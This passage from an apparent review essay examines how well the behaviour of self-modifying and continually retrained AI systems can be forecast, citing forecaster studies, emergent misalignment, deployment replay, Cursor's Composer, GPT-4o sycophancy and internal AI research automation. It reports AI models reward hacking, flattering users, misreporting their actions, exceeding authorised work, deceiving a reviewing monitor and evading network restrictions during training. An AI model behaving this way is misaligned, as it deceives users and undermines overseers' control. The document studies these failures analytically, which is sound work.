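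*Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) adds a forecaster to Hyperagents, a system by Zhang and colleagues in which a single program, the agent, both solves tasks and rewrites itself. The forecaster is a separate program that calls a language model. It reads the agent's current code and results, the proposed change, and records of earlier changes, then estimates the probability of each possible outcome on each task. A coding task has four possible outcomes: the agent's solution passes the tests, the solution fails them, the agent doesn't finish, or it finishes without producing a solution.

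The average of the success probabilities is the predicted score, ŷ. The editor has to revise its draft if

ŷ − b < y(parent)

where y(parent) is the score of the version it is modifying and b is the amount by which the forecaster has overestimated scores so far. Suppose the parent solved 3 of 10 tasks, the forecaster predicts a score of 0.35, and its past forecasts were 0.10 too high on average. The corrected forecast is 0.25, which is below 0.30, so the editor sees the forecast and gets one chance to revise. The forecaster then predicts the results of the revised version. The system records this forecast and tests the version even if the forecast is bad. If it tested only the promising versions, nobody would find out which of the pessimistic forecasts were wrong.

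Every five generations, the editor also analyses the forecaster's past errors and rewrites its code and instructions. The old and new forecasters then both predict the results of the next five modifications. The new forecaster replaces the old one only if it has a lower Brier score and predicts the overall score at least as well, ignoring any constant bias.

Xie and colleagues ran each method five times for 40 generations. Their main measure is the best score found so far, averaged over the generations, so runs that find good agents early score higher. On the Polyglot coding tasks, the median was 0.306 with the forecaster and 0.210 without it. They also tested the best agent from each run on 166 tasks not used in the search. The starting agent solved 16.27% of these. The median gain was 13.25 percentage points (22 tasks) with the forecaster and 5.42 points (9 tasks) without it.

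These gains don't show that the forecasts were accurate. The efficiency measure exaggerates some differences, because an agent had to solve four of ten preliminary tasks before it could attempt the other 50, and each task it didn't attempt counted as a failure. An agent that solved three of the ten therefore scored 3/60, or 0.05. In the median run, 45% of new versions reached the other 50 tasks with the forecaster, compared with 5% without it.

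Runs with the forecaster also used about 3.4 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write. When Xie and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tokens, the advantage on the efficiency measure fell from 46% to 10.9%. Some of the remaining advantage could come from the chance to revise, which might help even without a forecast. They tested this with several variants on the coding tasks. The success rates below are for all new versions on the ten preliminary tasks.

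| Forecaster | When the editor revises | Median success rate | Mean tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 17.00% | 49 |
| None | Always | 29.25% | 139 |
| Fixed | After a poor forecast | 28.25% | 135 |
| Updated | After a poor forecast | 29.50% | 170 |
| Updated | Always | 36.50% | 208 |

Revising every draft without a forecast worked almost as well as the paper's main method (fourth row). Revising every draft with a forecast worked best, so the forecasts may well contain useful information, but five runs are too few to be confident. On the efficiency measure, the main method was ahead of revision without forecasts by 0.044, with a 95% interval from −0.065 to 0.093.

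In one case, an edit left some instructions outside a string of text in a Python file, so the program couldn't run. The editor had noticed the damage but reached its limit on tool calls before repairing it. For every task, the forecaster gave a probability of 0.88 that the agent wouldn't finish. The editor then repaired the file, and the new version solved 11 tasks. The forecast was useful, although an ordinary syntax checker would have found the error with very little compute.

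### Whether the forecasts beat simple rules

The forecaster probably improved with experience. New forecasters had lower Brier scores than the ones they competed with in 19 of 28 comparisons. If each comparison were a fair coin toss, 19 or more successes would occur about 4% of the time. However, many of the comparisons come from the same run and involve forecasters with a shared history. They therefore aren't independent, and the evidence is weaker than it would be if they were.

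Xie and colleagues also tested successive forecasters on a fixed set of modifications from the first five generations. The final forecasters' errors were 8.7% to 24.4% lower than the original's, depending on the kind of task. But the editor improves the forecaster by studying past modifications, which may have included the ones in this test.

The paper gives less information about the forecasts' absolute accuracy. For one update, it reports that the Brier score on new modifications fell from 0.6169 to 0.5951. This version of the score sums the squared errors for all four outcomes, so it ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2. The forecaster did better than someone who gave each outcome a probability of 25%, who would score 0.75. But in an invented example where 30% of attempts passed, 60% failed the tests and 10% didn't finish, someone who gave those percentages for every task would score 1 − (0.3²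 + 0.6² + 0.1²), or 0.54. The updated forecaster's 0.5951 would then show no skill beyond knowing the usual rates.

Another simple rule is to forecast that every task will end as it did for the parent. A forecaster certain of this would score 0 on each task it got right and 2 on each task it got wrong, so it would beat 0.5951 if fewer than about 30% of the outcomes changed. Xie and colleagues don't report this comparison.

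The closest available comparison is a test on 15 modifications in which the forecaster could see the parent's code and results but not the proposed change. Seeing the change as well reduced the forecaster's error by 16.25%, so its forecasts did draw on the changed code. The test doesn't show whether the forecaster would beat the rule of copying the parent's results, because a language model guessing at the effects of a hidden change could easily do worse than that rule.

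Part of the improvement came from learning the usual success rates. In one run, the editor added code that calculated how often earlier agents had solved each task and included these figures in later forecasts. For a task called Beer Song, which the agent failed, the original forecaster had given a 57% chance of success and the updated one gave 32%.

Some of what a forecaster learned on two tasks also helped on a third. Xie and colleagues took a forecaster that had developed on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and used it while agents learned to grade mathematics. The agents' median accuracy on 100 new problems was four points higher than with a forecaster that started from scratch. But all five runs used the same transferred forecaster, so the result may not hold for other forecasters.

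### Predicting fixes and breakages

The editor can also forecast the effects of its own changes. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, built a system that improves a coding agent's harness, meaning the instructions, tools, memory and other software around its language model. With each edit, the editor lists the tasks it expects to fix and those it might break. The next round of testing on the same 89 tasks shows whether it was right. These are the averages over nine rounds, with the results of random guessing in brackets:

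| | Predictions that came true | Actual changes that it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 33.7% (6.5%) | 51.4% (10.6%) |
| Breakages | 11.8% (5.6%) | 11.1% (5.4%) |

The editor predicted about half of the fixes but only one in nine of the breakages. It designs each edit to fix particular failures, so its predictions of fixes partly restate what the edit is meant to do. A breakage can occur in any task that the agent used to pass. Some breakages also happen by chance, since the same agent may pass a task one day and fail it the next, and nobody could predict those from the edit. All nine rounds come from a single run, which raised the agent's success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%.

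Forecasting is also harder when several changes interact. Lin and colleagues tested the new memory, tools, middleware (software that controls how the agent runs) and main instructions by adding each one separately to the original agent. On the 55 tasks of medium difficulty, the separate effects add up to a gain of 18.1 points, but the full harness gained only 10. Across all 89 tasks, the effects add up to 8.8 points, and the actual gain was 7.3. Adding the effects would therefore have forecast the overall score fairly well, but the score on the medium tasks poorly.

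### Predicting descendants

An agent's current score may be a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine usually favour high-scoring agents as starting points for further changes. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' scores with the best scores their descendants reached in the same search. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44, depending on the search method and the tasks, so an agent's score accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation in its best descendant's score. This may be partly because a score from a small number of tasks is imprecise.

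Their alternative is to look at an agent's whole family:

estimate = tests passed by the agent and its descendants / tests they attempted

If an agent passes 3 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 12 of 20, the estimate is 15/30, or 0.5. After the researchers left out the results most closely related to the best descendant, the estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with that descendant's score on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. These correlations are weighted towards agents with more test results. Without the weighting they are 0.51 and 0.87, so neither is very precise.

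The family estimate is useful for choosing where a search should use its remaining computation. It is of little use before an agent has any descendants, which is when a company would most like to know where a modification will lead.

### A side effect that experts missed

The forecasters in these studies knew which tasks the researchers would score. But when a model's weights change, the important effect may be on behaviour that nobody thought to test.

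In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models on examples of code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models then also behaved badly when asked general questions. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, this included encouraging users to harm themselves and claiming that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not occur when the code was secure, or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. Researchers call this broad change after narrow training "emergent misalignment".

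Before publishing, the researchers asked other people to predict the result. Owain Evans, one of the team, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people in this "little survey" hadn't expected it, and that he knew of no earlier theory that predicted it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes the survey as preregistered and its respondents as experts.

This was a failure of forecasting, since the respondents didn't know the result. But it is only one case, and it is well known because it was surprising. Someone who always predicted that narrow training would have narrow effects might be right most of the time. To measure how well experts foresee side effects, researchers would have to ask them to predict the results of many training runs, including uneventful ones.

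Later work has made the effect easier to explain, but not yet easy to forecast. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread further from tasks that the original model had learned well. This might become a useful forecasting rule, but it comes from an artificial dataset with only six data points, and the researchers fitted it to results they already had.

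Small features of the training data can also change the outcome. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behaviour at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, mainly because of a difference in the length of the answers. Once the researchers had corrected for this, further training could make the models misaligned, then aligned, then misaligned again. A forecast based only on the meaning of the training examples would have been wrong.

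*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, and that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one behaviour. A company could therefore forecast the overall rate correctly and still miss the problem that matters to its customers.

People chose the training data in these experiments. A self-modifying agent that trains on its own code could train on security holes that nobody chose to include, which would make the side effects harder to anticipate.

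### Traits that somebody has defined

Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to forecast changes in known traits, such as flattery, by using persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers find it by comparing the model's activations when it shows a trait with those when it doesn't:

v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

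Researchers can measure how strongly a set of training examples points in the direction v associated with a trait, to predict whether training on those examples will strengthen the trait. In principle, a system could make this forecast for every batch of data before an agent trains on it. But someone has to define the trait first, and nobody had done that for emergent misalignment before it was discovered.

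To be useful over many generations, the vector must also keep its meaning as the model changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early in the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, could still strengthen the same traits in the finished model. Vectors can therefore still work after a lot of further training, but this doesn't show that they can forecast the effects of that training. An agent's own modifications might also alter them in ways that ordinary training doesn't.

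### Replaying real conversations

A developer can also estimate how a new model will behave by giving it conversations that people had with the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools it had used. Their forecast was the rate of each kind in these replies. After release, they applied the same checks to real conversations with the new model.

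For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before they looked at the real rates. However, they had updated the method after the model's release, so the forecasts were blind but not strictly made in advance. They analysed earlier releases in hindsight. Over 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release, the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates was 0.91.

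This correlation is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it seems. Some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others and may remain so from one release to the next, so repeating the old rates might also give a high correlation. Correlation also doesn't detect forecasts that are all wrong by the same factor. If every forecast were three times too high, the correlation would still be 1.

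Williams and colleagues therefore compared their method with the forecast that each rate would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations gave the better forecast for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but was no more accurate on average (p = 0.66). It was better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. So the method seems most useful when a rate changes by a larger factor, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will.

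Replaying conversations predicted the direction of these larger changes much better than OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past. On the categories that both methods covered, replaying conversations gave the correct direction in 12 of 13 cases, and the existing tests did so in 7. Across all categories, replaying conversations was right 84% of the time.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They traced most of this error to differences between the test environment and the real one. By replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations, they estimated that a perfect copy of the real environment would have reduced the largest error for any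 behaviour to a factor of about 2.5. Better engineering might solve much of the problem for ChatGPT, but the problem would be harder to solve for an agent that keeps changing its own tools, since the test environment would have to change with them.

Models rarely seem to recognise replayed conversations as tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests. This is an advantage because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

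Replaying conversations can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody has listed. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of the replayed replies would have discovered it before release. They ran this search in hindsight and call the result limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

Rare failures are much harder to find. In a related study using public conversations, OpenAI calculates that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of conversations. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) accepts that some failures will appear only after release and proposes looking for them in users' reactions. This could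 help a company respond quickly to failures, but it doesn't predict them.

A model's rates of misbehaviour vary even when the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category of misbehaviour, rates varied more within a single release than between one release and the next. Changes to the model's instructions and changes in what people asked may each explain some of this variation.

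The company with the refund agent could use the same method by replaying last month's conversations with each new version before adopting it. It would probably notice if the agent had started offering refunds to people who hadn't asked. It would be less likely to foresee a change in what customers ask for. The method also gives only average rates, not the case-by-case forecasts that Zhou and colleagues call for.

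### Side effects and distant generations

The studies only partly support the expectation that average scores and known traits are the easiest things to forecast and unlisted side effects the hardest. Experts did miss emergent misalignment, which wasn't on anyone's list. But calculator hacking was on the list for GPT-5.4 and still produced the largest error, and the editor in the harness experiment missed most breakages although it knew all 89 tasks. It isn't clear that average scores are easy to predict, because Xie and colleagues don't report how far their forecasts were from the truth.

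Whether a change is intended seems to matter more. The harness editor predicted its intended fixes much better than the damage it would do by accident. Replaying conversations predicted unintended changes fairly well, probably because Williams and colleagues ran the new model instead of trying to work out its behaviour from the training data. Running a modified version on a sample of old cases may often predict its behaviour better than reading the modification, though it takes more resources and requires the modified version to exist.

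That requirement limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Most of the forecasts here concern the next version, the next round of tests or the next release. To forecast the tenth generation of a self-modifying agent, someone would also have to predict the nine modifications in between. Only the Huxley-Gödel study looked at more distant descendants, and it found that an agent's own score was a weak guide to their performance.

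These studies also do not show how much harder forecasting becomes when the editor can change. Hyperagents would be a good system for testing this, because Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original editor made every modification. Xie and colleagues used only the version with a changeable editor, so they have no forecasts for the fixed-editor version to compare.

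## Records of AI models that are updated from use or help build their successors

Companies already retrain some models on users' reactions and use models to help build later ones. Their records cover real work on a far larger scale than the laboratory experiments. However, the companies weren't testing whether the results could be predicted, so we have to infer from their accounts what they expected, what happened and how they noticed.

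### A coding model retrained every five hours

Composer is a model that writes and edits code in Cursor, a program for software developers. Coding models usually train in simulated projects. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out that it is much easier to simulate a developer's computer than the developer. Cursor, the company behind the program, therefore also trains Composer on its users' reactions, in a repeating cycle:

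1. Cursor's software records how people respond to the current version and turns their responses into rewards. One cycle uses billions of tokens of conversation.
2. The training system calculates how to adjust the model's weights, and adjusts them.
3. The new version takes a series of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to make sure that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything they measure.
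4. If the results are good, the company releases the new version, and people's responses to it feed the next cycle.

The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The speed also helps the training, because the data come from the version about to be updated, or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues write that older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

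The editor here is the training procedure, which Composer can't change but Cursor's staff can.

Jackson and colleagues report that Composer 1.5 improved on three measures in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or a margin of error, so we can't tell how much of these changes is due to chance.

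The training also produced two unplanned behaviours. Composer often calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and the training procedure originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If success scores 1, failure scores −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task, a genuine attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores 0. Training then makes genuine attempts at this task less likely but doesn't penalise broken calls, so broken calls make up a growing share of responses. An engineer who had thought of this case could have predicted the result from the training rule. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as bad examples.

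Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on its edits and it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalise asking too often. Without a correction, Composer would have made far fewer edits. Jackson and colleagues say they caught this through monitoring and then changed the reward. They don't say how they discovered the broken calls.

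### Whether users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from real use, but argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want their code to work, so each attempt at cheating "essentially becomes a bug report".

This can only work if users notice the harm and their reactions reach the people or programs that set the reward. Cursor's examples don't fit the argument well. A broken tool call may have annoyed the user, but the training procedure discarded the whole example. A user who received a clarifying question, which may have been quite reasonable, couldn't see that edits were becoming rarer across all conversations. Cursor's staff saw the decline because they were measuring it.

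Users are even less likely to expose harm that takes months to appear. If Composer writes working code with a security hole, the user will probably keep it, and Cursor's A/B test counts a kept edit as a success. Composer currently receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is too soon for most such holes to be discovered. At the fastest rate of release, even a fault that users notice after one day may already have persisted through four more rounds of training.

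Cheating in a simulation can also be detected. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which an agent deletes a feature from a program and the model has to rebuild it. In one case, the model used a leftover cache file to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface that it was supposed to do without. Cursor found these problems with automated monitoring tools, before any user could have complained. Detection seems to depend more on whether anyone is looking for cheating than on whether the users are real.

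All of this comes from the company itself. Its description of the faults is easier to trust than its claim about users, because a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI had already learned in April 2025 that users' approval can be misleading. An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, caused it to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

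A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. The refund agent's ratings misled it in much the same way.

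Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the update's behaviour generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

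The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test accurately measured whether people would like the model when they tried it, but it was a poor forecast of whether the model would serve OpenAI's goals. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models had a section against flattery.

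Users helped to expose the problem. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery before OpenAI withdrew the update. This partly supports Cursor's argument, but OpenAI had also used user feedback as a reward, which had probably contributed to the fault. People noticed the flattery because it was extreme, and a milder version might have kept earning good ratings without attracting much attention.

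The testers' unease was the best warning OpenAI had. The reliability of such warnings is hard to judge because the company doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Even with that information, the five major updates to GPT-4o that OpenAI counted in the year after its launch would be too few to tell.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality block a release even when A/B results were good. Testers' opinions would get more weight, and volunteers would in some cases try a model first. These changes are sensible for a model that gets a major update every few months, but they would be difficult to apply to one that changes every five hours, because experts would have little time to study each version before the next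 replaced it.

### How much of its own development Claude leads

Models also do some of the work of building later models. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development is done by its model Claude. The estimate uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without any human involvement. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that none of the work had reached level 5.

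Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the measure from internal records such as Slack messages and used Claude to produce the ratings. According to the website Globaia, the ratings cover 378 kinds of task, and Anthropic compared them with ratings by its staff. Claude and the staff chose the same level 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task chose the same level only 35% of the time.

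Claude therefore seems to be no worse at this than a person. But an error of one level can move a task from "collaborates" to "leads", and the 26% figure depends on that distinction. Random errors are unlikely to explain the whole rise since February, although consistently rating Claude's work too highly could inflate every month's figure.

The figure describes who does the work, not whether the resulting models behave as Anthropic wants. There is also less human supervision than the word may suggest. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. One monitoring program checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, so the program blocked at least 21,000 actions. Another program flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which reached a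 person. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely did anything harmful, or that the monitor usually missed it when they did.

### How fast the next model arrives

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. People still controlled the work, and most of the acceleration came from researchers using AI as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

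If the estimate is right, a forecast about next year's models has to cover about as much progress as a two-year forecast used to. Someone who can predict behaviour only one generation ahead will also get less warning if generations come faster.

Most of the expert forecasts of this acceleration on record were too low. Globaia reports that in August even the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI, gave a speed-up of this size a chance of less than 4%. If the speed-up is real, a forecast of 4% has a Brier score of 0.96², or about 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up the work by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

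These forecasts may prove more accurate than they appear. The bottom of METR's range is 1.3, and the estimated acceleration in benchmark scores falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. All the forecasts also concern the speed of progress, and someone who misjudges when the next model will arrive could still predict how it will behave.

### Agents that correct faults in other models

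A model that helps build its successor might also help make it safer. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this with agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The tests covered ten faults that existing benchmarks can measure, including flattery, deception, reward hacking and giving in to disguised harmful requests.

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and write it up. Once a monitoring program had approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring. All five agents could see one another's results before they tried again. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

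closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.60 to 0.80 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, which favours methods that improve all of them. If a method closes 0.64 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.04 on another, the ordinary average is 0.34, but the geometric mean is √(0.64 × 0.04), or 0.16. A method scored zero unless it improved the model's score on every benchmark.

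The agents reduced all ten faults. For each fault, the method at the top of the leaderboard also did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. If each result had been a coin toss, ten out of ten would occur about once in a thousand times. So improvement on several known tests was good evidence of improvement on a related one the agents hadn't seen. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

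Most of the gains also appeared in longer conversations in which another program tried to provoke bad behaviour, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults they addressed. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas each winning method was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

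None of this required the agents to predict what a method would do, because they could try it in half an hour on one processor. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults may appear only after a model has been working for days, in which case nobody could run hundreds of trials. Agents of this kind also can't work on a fault that has no test. Before April 2025, OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, so such agents could not have worked on it there, even though researchers elsewhere were already studying it.

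In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's usual training for good behaviour. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

This is closer to a model shaping its successor than the work on small models was, but the evidence is weaker. Sonnet 5 used the audit to choose among its solutions, so the 65% may partly reflect a good fit to that audit. In the main experiments, the audit was a separate check on methods the agents had developed with other tests. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether such gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

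Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, in 10 it made training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to mislead the program that reviewed proposals. Some cases involved more than one of these. None of the paper's reported winners came from cheating. The true number of cases may be higher, since another copy of Opus 4.8 made the final judgement in each flagged case and might share the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

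In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of agents makes the next one safe. Their main concern is research that looks convincing but contains an error that neither people nor agents detect. They are less worried about a search that visibly fails, because people would then know they had no solution. They expect undetected errors where the work is hard to check, for example when it depends on judgement instead of a benchmark score. Chen and colleagues cite the same argument as a reason for choosing faults that benchmarks can measure, so their success doesn't answer the objection, which is about the faults they left out.

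### Tests that stopped a release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved the plan in late September after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the work that users had authorised. In some tests it misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it also sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe.

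The model had improved in another respect, as it was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance making an agent persistent with keeping it within its limits. A forecaster might have guessed that a more persistent agent would also be more likely to overstep its authority. It would have been much harder to guess whether the model would still meet OpenAI's standard, and OpenAI presumably would not have planned an October release if it had expected the model to fail.

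The outcome was better than with GPT-4o, probably in part because OpenAI now had tests for the behaviour that went wrong. The decision is also consistent with its 2025 promise to let such behaviour block a release. But the tests measured an existing model and didn't predict the decline before training, and OpenAI still had to investigate the cause afterwards.

Stopping a release doesn't prevent harm during development either. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to work offline got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A test given only at the end of training would have come too late to prevent this.

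### What companies choose to disclose

We know about these cases because the companies, or people speaking to journalists, decided to describe them. OpenAI described the GPT-4o update in fair detail, but only after the public had noticed the problem. It disclosed less about GPT-6.1 Astra. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and that the original news report didn't identify those evaluations. Without their names and scores, outsiders can't judge how large the decline was or whether another company's tests would have found it.

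Outside reviewers have the same difficulty even when a company gives them access. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, but Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help other developers go faster. This may be a good reason for secrecy, but readers still have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. Globaia adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and other research, before METR had reached any conclusions about it.

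Independent review can still expose weak arguments. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was that the report relied on a survey of how staff used the models. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the way it framed its questions. METR's own later figures came from informal polls in which staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

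Outsiders also don't know how many updates the companies make. Two known harmful updates would be 10% of 20 updates but only 0.1% of 2,000, and others may have gone unnoticed. At its fastest pace, Cursor could release more than 1,700 versions of Composer in a year, and Jackson and colleagues describe two faults without saying how many versions had them. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't announced the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Some models never reach the public, and METR's estimate for Anthropic relies partly on several that the company had trained but not released.

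Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has said it will let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. The evaluators could publish a count of both the updates that went well and those that didn't, if the company let them.

Even a complete count would cover only models under human control. Cursor's staff rewrote the reward when Composer exploited it, OpenAI's managers withdrew one model and held back another, and people at Anthropic approve the work that Claude leads. We can't tell from the companies' records how any of these lineages would have developed without such intervention.

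The same records could also be used to make forecasts. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the faults of generation N + 1 from what its developers knew at generation N, and checking the predictions against past generations. The companies hold most of the data needed for this, including the results for versions they never released.

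## Records of adaptive systems in aircraft and medicine

Aircraft engineers began asking in the 1950s whether they could trust a system that adjusts itself in flight, and medical regulators now face a similar question about software that changes after approval. The aircraft record is especially useful because it includes a fatal accident that several groups have investigated.

### A controller that sets its own gains

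An aircraft's controller compares the motion the pilot wants with the actual motion, and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. The gain, K, determines how strongly it reacts:

surface movement = K × (wanted rate of turn − actual rate of turn)

The best value of K depends on air density. Moving a control surface has little effect in thin air, so K must be large there, but the same K overcorrects in dense air. As a simplified example, suppose the controller acts once per step and M measures how strongly the surfaces act on the aircraft. After each step, the remaining error is (1 − KM) times the previous one. If K is 50 and M is 0.01, the error halves each time. If M rises to 0.044 while K stays at 50, the error is multiplied by −1.2, so the aircraft swings past the target by a larger amount at every step.

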